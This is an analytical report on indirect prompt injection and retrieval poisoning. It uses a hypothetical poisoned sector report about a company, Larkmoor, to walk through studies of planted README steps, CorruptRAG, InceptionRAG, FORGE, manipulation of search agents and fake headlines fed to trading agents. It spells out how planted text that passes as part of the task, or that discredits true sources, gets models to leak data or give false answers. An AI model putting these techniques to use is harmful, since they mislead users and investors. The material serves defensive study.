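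Researchers worded a step added to README files as a direct instruction, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team or a company policy, and tested each version in three runs of 200 files. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that the direct version succeeded about 84% of the time. Suggestions succeeded least often, partly because the agent treated them as optional and skipped them. The team and policy versions fell in between.

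This result shows that a clear instruction does better than a vague one when both seem to belong to the task. Even the direct version looked like an ordinary setup step among other setup steps. None of the four versions told the agent to ignore its user, so the result doesn't show how well an explicit override would have worked.

The agent's behavior also depended on the type of action. In a smaller test with seven trials per action, the agent uploaded the private file in six trials but emailed it in only one. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email, but not file transfers, as risky.

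The 84% figure is a poor guide to what would happen in the Larkmoor case. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and models have become much more resistant since. More importantly, an agent that installs software is supposed to do what the README says, whereas an assistant that reads a sector report has no reason to follow instructions in it. The researchers also ran a simulation with four other models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 150 trials each. In 46–79% of trials, the models tried to use a function that would have leaked data. The main result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, but these four models are also old by now.

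Fifteen people then reviewed three of the altered files each, and none identified the planted step as suspicious. Of the 45 reviews, 24 contained no comment on it, 18 mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing, and three expressed vague unease. The planted step was in plain view, so the wealth manager can't assume that an analyst who reads a document will notice a visible instruction. However, the researchers had asked for comments on clarity without mentioning security. The participants were technically trained people aged 23 to 30 from one university, and because there were only 15 of them, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18%. Professionals who were looking for an attack might have done much better.

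In a smaller experiment, Howard (2026) tested several kinds of hidden request in one document. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* describes two copies of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second copy's extractable text also contained a sixth algebra problem and requests for an AI solver to identify its provider and version, deal with a cryptographic signature and reproduce a line from the film *The Shining*. Howard gave each copy to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

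With the ordinary copy, both assistants solved the printed problems. With the altered copy, both also solved the hidden sixth problem, though each noted that it wasn't part of the printed quiz, and Codex said it was treating notes addressed to AI systems as content, not instructions. Neither assistant reproduced the film line, complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Of the added requests, they followed only the one that resembled the quiz's other algebra problems.

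This result is consistent with the idea that text resembling the task gets past a model's defences more easily, but the experiment produced only four answer sheets, one for each combination of assistant and copy, and another run might have gone differently. It is also debatable whether solving the sixth problem was a failure. Howard had asked for a complete answer sheet, and both assistants told him where the extra problem came from, so a teacher could have deleted it. An assistant that recommended Larkmoor and mentioned that a hidden note had asked it to would do the client little harm. An instruction to leave something out is more dangerous, because the client may never know that anything is missing.

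None of these studies compares how often an open override and an instruction written as a natural part of the task succeed when the model and the goal are the same. It is reasonable to infer from how models are trained and from Howard's four answer sheets that text disguised as part of the task works better, but this still needs a proper test.

### How often recent models obey

Developers now publish their own measurements of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. According to TechFeed, it has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic wanted a new benchmark because its models had nearly reached the maximum score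 on an earlier one.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate browsing test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are typical, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

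OpenAI's own figures come from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time when the attack was in the user's message and 3.77% of the time when it was in content the model received through a tool. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio of about 75 to 1 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Sol learned to put the operator's instructions above the user's far better than it learned to disregard commands in documents.

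OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for Astra's predecessor to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures are averages per attack query. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of queries or the chance that an attacker would succeed within several tries. OpenAI also trained Astra on automated attacks of the same general kind, so the result may better measure resistance to attacks like GPT-Red's than to those a person would invent.

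Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks in different settings, so they can't be used to rank the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% on OpenAI's test and 20.0% on Gray Swan's aren't directly comparable either, because the second figure allows 15 attempts.

Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat found that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 described an improvement over earlier models but gave no absolute rate, so figures for Gemini models have to come from outside researchers.

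*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models from early 2026 in OpenClaw, an agent that can use email, chat, files, the web and, in this test, a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent ran on a real machine with test accounts. The researchers planted instructions to leak private data, switch off security settings, run unsafe code or transfer money, and tried 169 cases on each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

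| Where the instruction was | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| File on the computer | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
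| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Of the 18 planted instructions that Opus 4.6 obeyed, 15 came from group chats. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw's code put messages from anyone in a group chat under the marker for the user, while emails and web pages went under the marker for tool output. But the group-chat attacks also differed in wording, since they addressed the agent directly, and the researchers didn't try the same message under both markers. Their results therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the marker alone, and they don't necessarily contradict the finding that models pay little attention to markers.

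It does give the wealth manager a reason to check where the assistant's software puts retrieved passages. Some simple RAG systems paste them into the same message as the client's question, so the model doesn't even have a marker to distinguish them from the question.

The web post is the closest of these sources to the Larkmoor report, because the agent fetched it as reference material. The file on the computer was a to-do list, which an agent has more reason to act on, and four of the five models obeyed it more often than they obeyed the web post. The fifth, Opus 4.6, obeyed neither. As with the README files, models seem more likely to obey a planted instruction in a document that normally contains instructions.

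Zhao and colleagues ran each case once and report no margins of error. Zero successes in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and four repository cases are too few to estimate a rate. They used an OpenAI model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and also checked what had happened on the machine. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October for agents that use the command line, also records the source of each planted instruction, which should help show whether the differences can be replicated.

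### What these rates leave out

A published attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a computer through its screen. It also reports that a tool that adapts its attacks to the target succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The higher coding rates for Opus 4.8 don't show that it resists attacks less well than Opus 4.6, because it may have faced a better attacker.

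Safeguards outside the model also affect the figures. In an earlier test of Anthropic's browser agent, with roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result, Opus 4.5 failed 8.0% of the time on its own and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. The wealth manager may buy access to the same model without getting all the safeguards its developer uses in its own products.

For the Larkmoor case, the largest gap in these tests is in the attackers' goals. LivePI's planted instructions call for conspicuous harm, such as stealing data or transferring money, and the Gray Swan benchmark tests agents at coding, tool use and operating a screen. Neither measures whether an assistant will describe a company a little too favourably. A model may have learned to refuse to send away passwords but not to distrust a note about which risks to mention. But Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much more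 willing to email a suspicious link than to give a fixed answer, so a seemingly milder request doesn't always succeed more often. These tests can't show whether the Larkmoor instruction's success rate would be above or below 0.2%.

### A low rate over many readings

Even a rate that low isn't negligible if many clients ask questions that retrieve the same report. Let p be the chance that the model obeys the instruction on one reading, and n the number of readings. If each reading is independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that the model obeys at least once is:

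P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reading independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 3% for 15 readings, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. The expected number of successes in 1,000 readings is two.

Published results for repeated attempts show that the independence assumption is too pessimistic. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

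| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

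The measured rate is lower every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An average success rate of 4.7% can combine scenarios where attacks nearly always fail with scenarios where they often succeed. Further attempts soon succeed in the easier scenarios but add little in the harder ones.

Independence is even less likely in the Larkmoor case, because every client's question would retrieve the same planted text. Suppose that 99 out of 100 such texts never work on a given model, and the remaining one works on 20% of readings. The average success rate is still 0.2%, or two expected successes in 1,000 readings. But an attacker with a single text has only a 1% chance of misleading anyone. If theirs is the one that works, it will mislead the model about 200 times.

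## Why a language model believes retrieved text

A model can ignore every instruction in the Larkmoor report and still mislead the client. An attacker using false-content poisoning could replace the hidden request with a visible, false claim that Larkmoor has paid off its loans. The attack then works if the model believes the claim, meaning only that it uses the claim as a fact in its answer.

To reject a false statement in a retrieved document, the model would have to judge whether the statement is true. Recognising that the words come from an outsider isn't enough, because the model is supposed to get its facts from retrieved documents.

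### Why passages outweigh what the model learned in training

Operators usually tell the model to answer from the retrieved passages, because ignoring them whenever they conflict with its training data would defeat the purpose of retrieval. A wealth manager, for example, wants the assistant to use this morning's filing even if it contradicts older information about the company from the model's training.

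A retrieved passage is also more specific than what the model remembers from training. The model may have only a vague association between Larkmoor and lithium, while the passage gives a dated figure that the model can copy into its answer.

The model can't check a retrieved passage without consulting another source. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted text announcing that Tim Cook left Apple in 2024 to run OpenAI. If the news were true, a model trained before 2024 would receive much the same text, so a conflict with what it learned in training doesn't show that the text is false.

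A direct test of memory against context would first ask each question without documents, keep only the questions the model answered correctly, and then ask them again with a false passage:

override rate = P(false answer with the passage | correct answer without it)

In one comparison, Zou and colleagues planted five copies of each question, which took all five places in the model's context and gave it no information. Working only from memory, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 2–6% of questions. When the researchers planted false passages instead, it did so for 91–99%. The passages therefore caused nearly all the false answers, though the comparison doesn't show how often the model could have answered correctly from memory. The prompt also told the model to base its answer on the context, so these rates partly measure how well it follows the operator's instructions.

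### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Later studies of false-content poisoning use PoisonedRAG as their starting point. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet:

- Retrieval condition: the text must be among the K passages that the retriever returns for the target question.
- Generation condition: the model must give the attacker's chosen answer when that text is its only context.

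A planted text must match the question and support the false answer, but these conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but supports no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one that matches the question and another, written by a language model, that supports the false answer.

The researchers planted five such texts per question in three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO) and tested 100 questions on each. Without access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions with Google's PaLM 2, and on 88–99% across all eight models. The software counted any answer that contained the attacker's chosen words as a success. When the researchers read the Natural Questions answers themselves, they counted 92% as successes for GPT-4, compared with the software's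 97%. The attack succeeded less often, on 52–72% of questions, against an agent that searched in several steps.

PoisonedRAG's attack had almost no effect on questions it wasn't written for. When tested on 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of its answers changed. The Larkmoor attacker doesn't know the client's question, so they can't expect success rates as high as PoisonedRAG's.

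Because there were five planted texts and five places in the context, the model also received few or no passages that contradicted the planted ones. Two later studies repeated the attack with more contradicting passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) planted one text per question, and *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted two in a system that retrieved ten. All three studies tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so their results can be roughly compared.

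| PoisonedRAG texts planted, and passages retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five planted, five retrieved | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| One planted, five retrieved | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| Two planted, ten retrieved | 33% | 57% | 52% |

The teams used different questions and prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. The large drop after the first row suggests that accurate passages protect the model, but the model still gave the false answer more than half the time when one false passage appeared with four others. One reason may be that the other passages often contain nothing useful. In the 2025 study's sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer among the five retrieved.

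### CorruptRAG: one document that discredits the others

The 2025 study's own attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one planted text per question. The text states the false answer and describes the true one as outdated. The model can then treat each accurate passage as an example of the outdated information described in the planted text.

CorruptRAG succeeded for 84–98% of questions across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. A single PoisonedRAG text, written without access to the retriever, succeeded for 52–83% on the same models. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added accurate material supporting the correct answer, which cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

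The researchers attribute the effect to models' tendency to trust recent information. The attack still worked when they deleted key words such as "latest" one at a time. But each version kept some other reference to time, so the test can't distinguish a preference for recent information from the effect of contradicting the other passages outright.

In the Larkmoor case, the report could claim that the company refinanced after its last accounts. The genuine filing, which shows heavy debt, would then look like the outdated information the report had warned about. The claim would be plausible because financial figures do go out of date, and only a later filing could settle it.

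CorruptRAG's attacker knows the question and its correct answer, and the questions have short factual answers. In a second version of the attack, a language model rewrites the planted text as ordinary prose to mislead the system on related questions too. That would suit the Larkmoor attacker better, but this version's 85–97% success rate was measured on questions the attacker had targeted.

### InceptionRAG: a false conclusion the model draws itself

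InceptionRAG divides the false claim between two documents. In its main example, the attacker wants the system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, which France won. One document says that Argentina won a different tournament, and the other says that the same team won both that tournament and the World Cup. Neither document contains the false answer, but a model that combines them will reach it.

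When two of the ten retrieved documents were planted, the full attack succeeded for 83–90% of questions on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much of this success depends on repeated attempts. The attacker adds lines to make the documents more convincing, tries up to 25 variants for each question on the target system, and keeps one that works. The success rate was 22–65% with a single fixed set of added lines and 40–66% with no added lines. The Larkmoor attacker probably can't test variants on the assistant, so these lower figures are more relevant.

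Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to this attack. They support this by comparing models of different sizes. On Natural Questions, InceptionRAG succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. But those two models also differ in age, training and ability to follow instructions, and the researchers tuned the attack separately for each target. Giving identical documents to one model with its reasoning switched on and off would test the claim more directly.

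The paper includes one model sold specifically for reasoning, xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The table compares its average results over the three collections with those of two models that don't reason at length before answering.

| Planted text | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command to give the false answer | 62% | 58% | 53% |
| Command based on hijacking templates | 67% | 44% | 41% |
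| False statement (PoisonedRAG) | 48% | 53% | 46% |
| InceptionRAG without added lines | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| InceptionRAG, full attack | 82% | 87% | 84% |

Grok falls between the other models in both of the last two rows, whereas it should stand out if stronger reasoning made the attack work better. Without the added lines, it was the most vulnerable of the three on Natural Questions and the least vulnerable on MS MARCO. The results support the weaker claim that a model must be able to connect the two documents before they can mislead it, which some small models fail to do. Among models that can, the paper has no good evidence that better reasoning increases vulnerability.

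It also doesn't show that reasoning protects the model. The prompt told each model to answer from the context, allowed no more than 100 tokens of output, and asked only for a final answer, so a model had little opportunity to report that its sources disagreed. A defence discussed in a later section has the model answer from each passage separately, which prevents it from combining the two documents.

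The first three rows are also the closest thing here to a replication of PoisonedRAG on a newer model. From GPT-3.5 to Grok 4 Fast, released in 2025, the success rate fell by 9 points for one kind of command and 26 for the other, but by only 2 for false statements. We would expect this if developers train models to distrust commands in documents, because a false statement resembles the evidence the model is meant to use. Results from one newer model, already a year old, aren't enough to establish a trend.

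### FORGE: false documents that steer the next search

A deep-research agent uses its first search results to plan later searches, so a false document can influence both what the agent writes and what it investigates. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted sets of up to five documents that argue for a false conclusion step by step and refer to one another's findings. In one example, the documents claim that mainstream fusion research has failed and that sonofusion, fusion driven by sound waves, has overtaken it. An agent asked about the state of commercial fusion made sonofusion a separate research topic, and its searches on that topic retrieved more of the planted documents.

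The researchers used the open-source agent GPT Researcher with three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. To score each report, a language model extracted 30 claims and judged whether each matched a claim in the planted documents:

score = Σ (weight of each matching claim) / Σ (weight of every claim)

The weights range from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a statement that frames the whole topic. Across 25 questions, five planted documents produced an average score of 26.4%.

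In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the research plan from that of the evidence. They saved the plans from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then reran each plan with either one or five planted documents available to its searches.

| Source of the plan | One planted document available | Five available |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
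| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Under the first plan, adding four false documents did not change the score, presumably because the agent's searches rarely led to them. The second plan raised the score even with only one planted document. The bottom-right cell has the same set-up as the main experiment, which scored 26.4%, so repeated runs can differ by about three points, much less than the effect of the plan. When the researchers reminded the agent of the original question at each planning step, the score on a subset of ten questions fell from 38.5% to 18.3%, which also suggests that planning matters.

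Further rounds of research didn't change the overall score much, but they changed how the false material appeared. It appeared mostly in the framing of the topic in short runs, while longer runs stated more of it as plain factual claims, which a reader may be less inclined to question.

If the wealth manager used such an agent, the Larkmoor report could lead the agent to focus its later searches on the company's low extraction costs. If the agent never searches for the filing on Larkmoor's debt, it can't use that filing to correct its answer.

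The researchers describe their scores as an upper bound for attacks through the web. They mixed the planted documents with real search results and ranked everything by relevance, ignoring each site's reputation and age. They also chose the claim weights themselves, without testing how strongly each kind of claim affects readers.

### What makes a passage convincing

These attacks also give some evidence about which features of a text make a model accept it, although researchers designed most of them to succeed, not to test one feature at a time.

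Checking retrieved passages for relevance offers limited protection. Zou and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that check whether retrieved passages are useful before relying on them. The attack still succeeded for 70–87% of questions because its false passages were about the right subject.

An authoritative tone seems to add less than one might expect. In the InceptionRAG tests, Zhang and colleagues added lines chosen at random from a pool. Some lines presented a passage as the official record, and others asserted that its two subjects were equivalent. These additions raised success by about 4 points on average. In the FORGE tests, an earlier attack called AuthChain, which relies on signs of authority, scored 18.8%, slightly below the 20.6% for a varied set of false documents without supporting arguments.

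Argument and apparent agreement had larger effects. When Pan and colleagues added a chain of reasoning to each document in that varied set, the score rose from 20.6% to 27.9%. Making the documents also refer to one another raised it to 38.5%. The test used only ten questions, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain, particularly the first.

Agreement is strong evidence when sources are independent. In terms of odds, a careful reader would update a belief like this:

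new odds = old odds × P(report makes the claim | claim is true) / P(report makes the claim | claim is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that Larkmoor repaid its loans, and that a report of repayment is three times as likely if Larkmoor did repay as if it didn't. One such report raises the probability to about 14%. Five independent reports raise it to about 93%, because each one multiplies the odds by 3. But if one person wrote all five, the last four add almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 14%. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but PoisonedRAG's success also rose with the number of false passages in the context, and the model had no reliable way to tell that they shared an author.

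None of the four studies varied only the sources a passage cites, so they can't show whether citing respectable sources would make the Larkmoor report more convincing. The agents' existing beliefs may also matter, and may be one reason they seldom recommended BananaCoin.

### An instruction or a false claim in the Larkmoor report

In the CorruptRAG tests, a detector based on a language model caught 95% of planted commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts. It also flagged 20% of the clean texts in the CorruptRAG test, twice the rate for the CorruptRAG texts themselves. Telling the answering model not to follow instructions in its passages lowered the success rate of planted commands from 78% to 63% but barely changed that of CorruptRAG texts.

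Other filters gave less consistent results. In InceptionRAG, Zhang and colleagues tested five filters against PoisonedRAG's false statements and two kinds of command, plain and template-based. Only two of the filters let false statements through more often than either kind of command. One of the other three asks a language model whether a passage is likely to cause a wrong answer. On average, 18% of previously successful false statements still worked after this check, compared with 26% of template-based commands and fewer than 1% of plain ones. An operator who screens only for commands will miss false claims, but it is possible to screen for both.

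Retrievers also return false content somewhat more often than commands. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned about 73% of the commands, even though each included the target question, and 96% of the PoisonedRAG texts. The gap would probably be smaller for Larkmoor, whose instruction takes up only a small part of a relevant passage.

The legal comparison is an inference, since none of the hidden-text cases described earlier concerned securities. Market abuse rules in the United States and the European Union cover both false statements about a security and deceptive schemes. A shareholder who falsely publishes that Larkmoor has no debt has made a checkable statement about an important fact and stands to profit from it, but might plead an honest mistake. With the hidden instruction, every visible sentence could be true, so a prosecutor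 would have to make the less familiar argument that a message to software was a deceptive scheme. An honest mistake would be hard to plead, though, because people don't accidentally hide an order to omit a company's debt. Compared with the false claim, the hidden instruction would therefore probably be harder to prove deceptive but would make intent easier to prove.

One document can contain both false claims and commands. InceptionRAG already mixes them, since some of its added lines tell the model how to treat the two subjects. An attacker could also put a false claim in hidden text, as Liu and Ming did in their extraction tests. An analyst looking at the page would not see the claim, and a detector that looks only for commands would miss it.

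Combining an instruction with a false claim may gain the attacker little. Suppose that a model obeys the instruction on 0.2% of readings and believes the false claim on 30%, an invented figure. If the two were independent, at least one would work on:

1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.30) = 30.1% of readings

The instruction adds only a tenth of a percentage point and could make the attack less likely to succeed overall. When Claude noticed the hidden text in the RWA.io report, it warned the user about the whole file. A similar warning about the Larkmoor report would also give the client reason to doubt the report's claims about debt.

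## What poisoned retrieval does to financial advice

The Larkmoor attack succeeds only if a client puts retirement savings into the company's shares. The finance experiments below all stop earlier, when the system recommends an investment or decides on a trade, and no client reads the result.

### How often search agents recommended a planted investment

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, ran the test closest to the Larkmoor case. They gave 13 models from eight developers a search tool and asked 44 questions. Eleven were about finance, such as how to compare funds or choose an investment strategy, and the rest were about health, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service for the attacker to promote. Every model answered each question once with ordinary search results and six times with planted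 ones, with a different kind of attack each time.

A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the invented product. Its rules counted a recommendation as an endorsement even if it came with a generic disclaimer. The finance rules give the example of an answer that suggests an investment for a retirement allocation and tells the user to consult an adviser first. This rule is sensible because the same disclaimer would accompany a sound recommendation and gives the user no information about the product. The wealth manager's standing instructions also call for a risk warning, so a test that excused answers with warnings would pass almost any answer about Larkmoor.

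| What the attacker planted | Endorsed, finance questions | Endorsed, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the AI system | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| False search summary above a neutral page | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authoritative source | 2.1% | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 18.2% | 37.2% |

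Across six attacks, each tested on 143 finance answers, the models endorsed the planted investment in 45 of 858 answers, about 5%. Google's three Gemini models gave 31 of those 45 endorsements. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed it in 24.2% of its finance answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus never did. With clean search results, no model endorsed any of the invented products, so the planted pages must have caused the endorsements.

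Hidden instructions, the form of attack in the Larkmoor report, never worked on a finance question. But the 143 answers came from only 11 questions, and each planted instruction openly addressed an AI system. Models may have learned to distrust such instructions. The researchers did not test hidden text worded as an editorial note, the kind used in the RWA.io report.

Finance had the lowest endorsement rate of the four subjects. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but their judging rules suggest that some of the planted claims promised high returns, which is good reason to doubt them. The claim that Larkmoor is the safer choice among lithium producers is much more modest.

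The endorsement rate also leaves out answers that moved towards the attacker's aim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0, for full agreement with a reference answer, to 1, for full adoption of the attacker's claim. They then compared each score with the one the tested model received when it answered from clean results. Of the 813 finance answers that didn't endorse the product, 75 (about 9%) had moved by at least 0.3, compared with 5% for the other subjects. These 75 outnumbered the 45 outright endorsements. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the planted investment in one of its 66 finance answers, but another 14 shifted this far. Some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation, since even attacks that almost never led to an endorsement produced them 2.5–2.7% of the time.

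An answer shifted by a poisoned document is bad for the client even if it doesn't endorse anything. If the assistant named several lithium producers and described Larkmoor slightly too favorably, the answer might not count as a successful attack under the researchers' rule, but it would still give the client a distorted picture of the risk.

The researchers set up the first search to always return the planted material in the top one or three places, so the experiment didn't test whether the Larkmoor report would rank that high. They also removed phrases that weakened the planted pages' claims, such as advice to use the product alongside others.

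Another test on Gemini 3 Flash, covering all four subjects, varied the number of planted pages. When the pages seemed independent, endorsements rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single page made no clear difference. An attacker would therefore gain less by publishing the Larkmoor report on three websites than by writing three different documents that reached the same conclusion.

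### Systems that trade without asking

The wealth manager's assistant can only advise. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, places such systems at level 0 of a four-level scale, where people take every action. At level 3, an agent manages a portfolio and nobody approves individual transactions. The remaining finance experiments concern systems that decide on trades themselves, and show how planted text affects a decision when no client or adviser can intervene.

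In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems. None of the papers describes a system that records where a news item came from and checks it against a second source before trading. A firm that builds on one of these designs may add its own checks. But AI agents are already trading, and Wang and Saxena cite a figure from the broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 accounts traded by them by September 2026.

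They also tested the trading decisions of three current models. Each model received a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, sometimes with an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them, usually the whole position. A sale isn't necessarily a mistake, since a human trader might sell on the same headline. The more serious problem is that DeepSeek and Gemini never waited for confirmation.

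The researchers then replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything after reading a version of a fake press release about the technology company Emulex. They responded differently to a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account that reported explosions at the White House. Luna nearly always held its shares and said the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the others it recognised the hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently remembered the incident from its training data, which would not help against a new report about Larkmoor.

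Wang and Saxena used these decisions in a simulated market. With 400 agents holding 300 shares each, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The agents held about $12 million of a thinly traded stock, and all the sell orders arrived within four minutes. The Larkmoor attack would be much slower. If it misled 40 clients and each bought $10,000 of shares over several weeks, they would spend $400,000 in total. This might hardly move the price of an established producer, so the attacker could gain very little even if the clients suffered a serious loss.

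### False news compared with commands

In October, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared false news with commands to the model. Its main test used 15 American stocks and a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Wang and Saxena added planted text directly to the agent's news and counted an attack as successful if the agent's order differed from the one it gave without that text. False or slanted financial information succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs, and commands succeeded in 14% of 3,000. Some of the commands were meant to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. Without those commands, the rate was 16%.

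The comparison is less clear than those figures suggest, because one group of texts classed as information also contained an instruction. These texts gave the agent a few selected indicators and told it to decide on those alone, which reads like part of the agent's task. They succeeded 52.5% of the time. This supports the idea that a model is more likely to follow an instruction that suits its task than an open command to change its behaviour, but it doesn't prove it, because the texts also supplied information that could have changed the decision by itself.

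In this test, a false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a report of weak earnings changed 22%. This helps an attacker who owns shares in the company and wants others to buy. The researchers attribute the difference to the agents' starting positions. Most had no shares and planned no trade, so good news could prompt them to buy, but they had nothing to sell in response to bad news.

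Wang and Saxena also varied signs of credibility while keeping the central claim the same. For a report that a chief executive had been arrested, removing the named source or the signs of urgency reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. This is stronger evidence that such signs matter than the false-content studies provided, but Wang and Saxena tried each version of the report only five times, on one stock. A research report may also depend on different signs of credibility than breaking news does.

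The main test presented the planted text under a label that marked it as adversarial. A smaller comparison presented false news both with the label and as an ordinary headline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the label was present, but changed it in 46% of trials without it. The other three models changed theirs in 60–72% of trials without the label. The comparison didn't include commands, so it doesn't show their effect without the label.

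Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the strongest false reports. But those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false claim. The wealth manager's licensed feed might supply the filing that shows Larkmoor's debt. That would be a harder test for the attacker, and the researchers leave it to future work.

### Headlines that people and software read differently

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways a person wouldn't see. *Invisible Headline Trading Loss* (2026), an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database of attacks, describes two methods. One added hidden words with a false negative meaning. The other replaced letters in a company's name with look-alikes, so the software failed to connect the story with the right stock.

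Wang and Saxena report that one day of altered headlines lowered the trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Promptfoo calls it a 17.7% reduction, which could instead mean that the system lost 17.7% of its usual return. If the system would otherwise have earned 30%, losing 17.7 percentage points would leave 12.3%, while a 17.7% reduction would leave 24.7%. Either way, this is the worst result, and Promptfoo gives about 3.5% as the more usual loss. It also notes that the system stayed profitable, which would make the attack hard to notice.

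The table compares the four experiments by what the attacker planted and how it reached the system.

| Experiment | Commands to the model | False content | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
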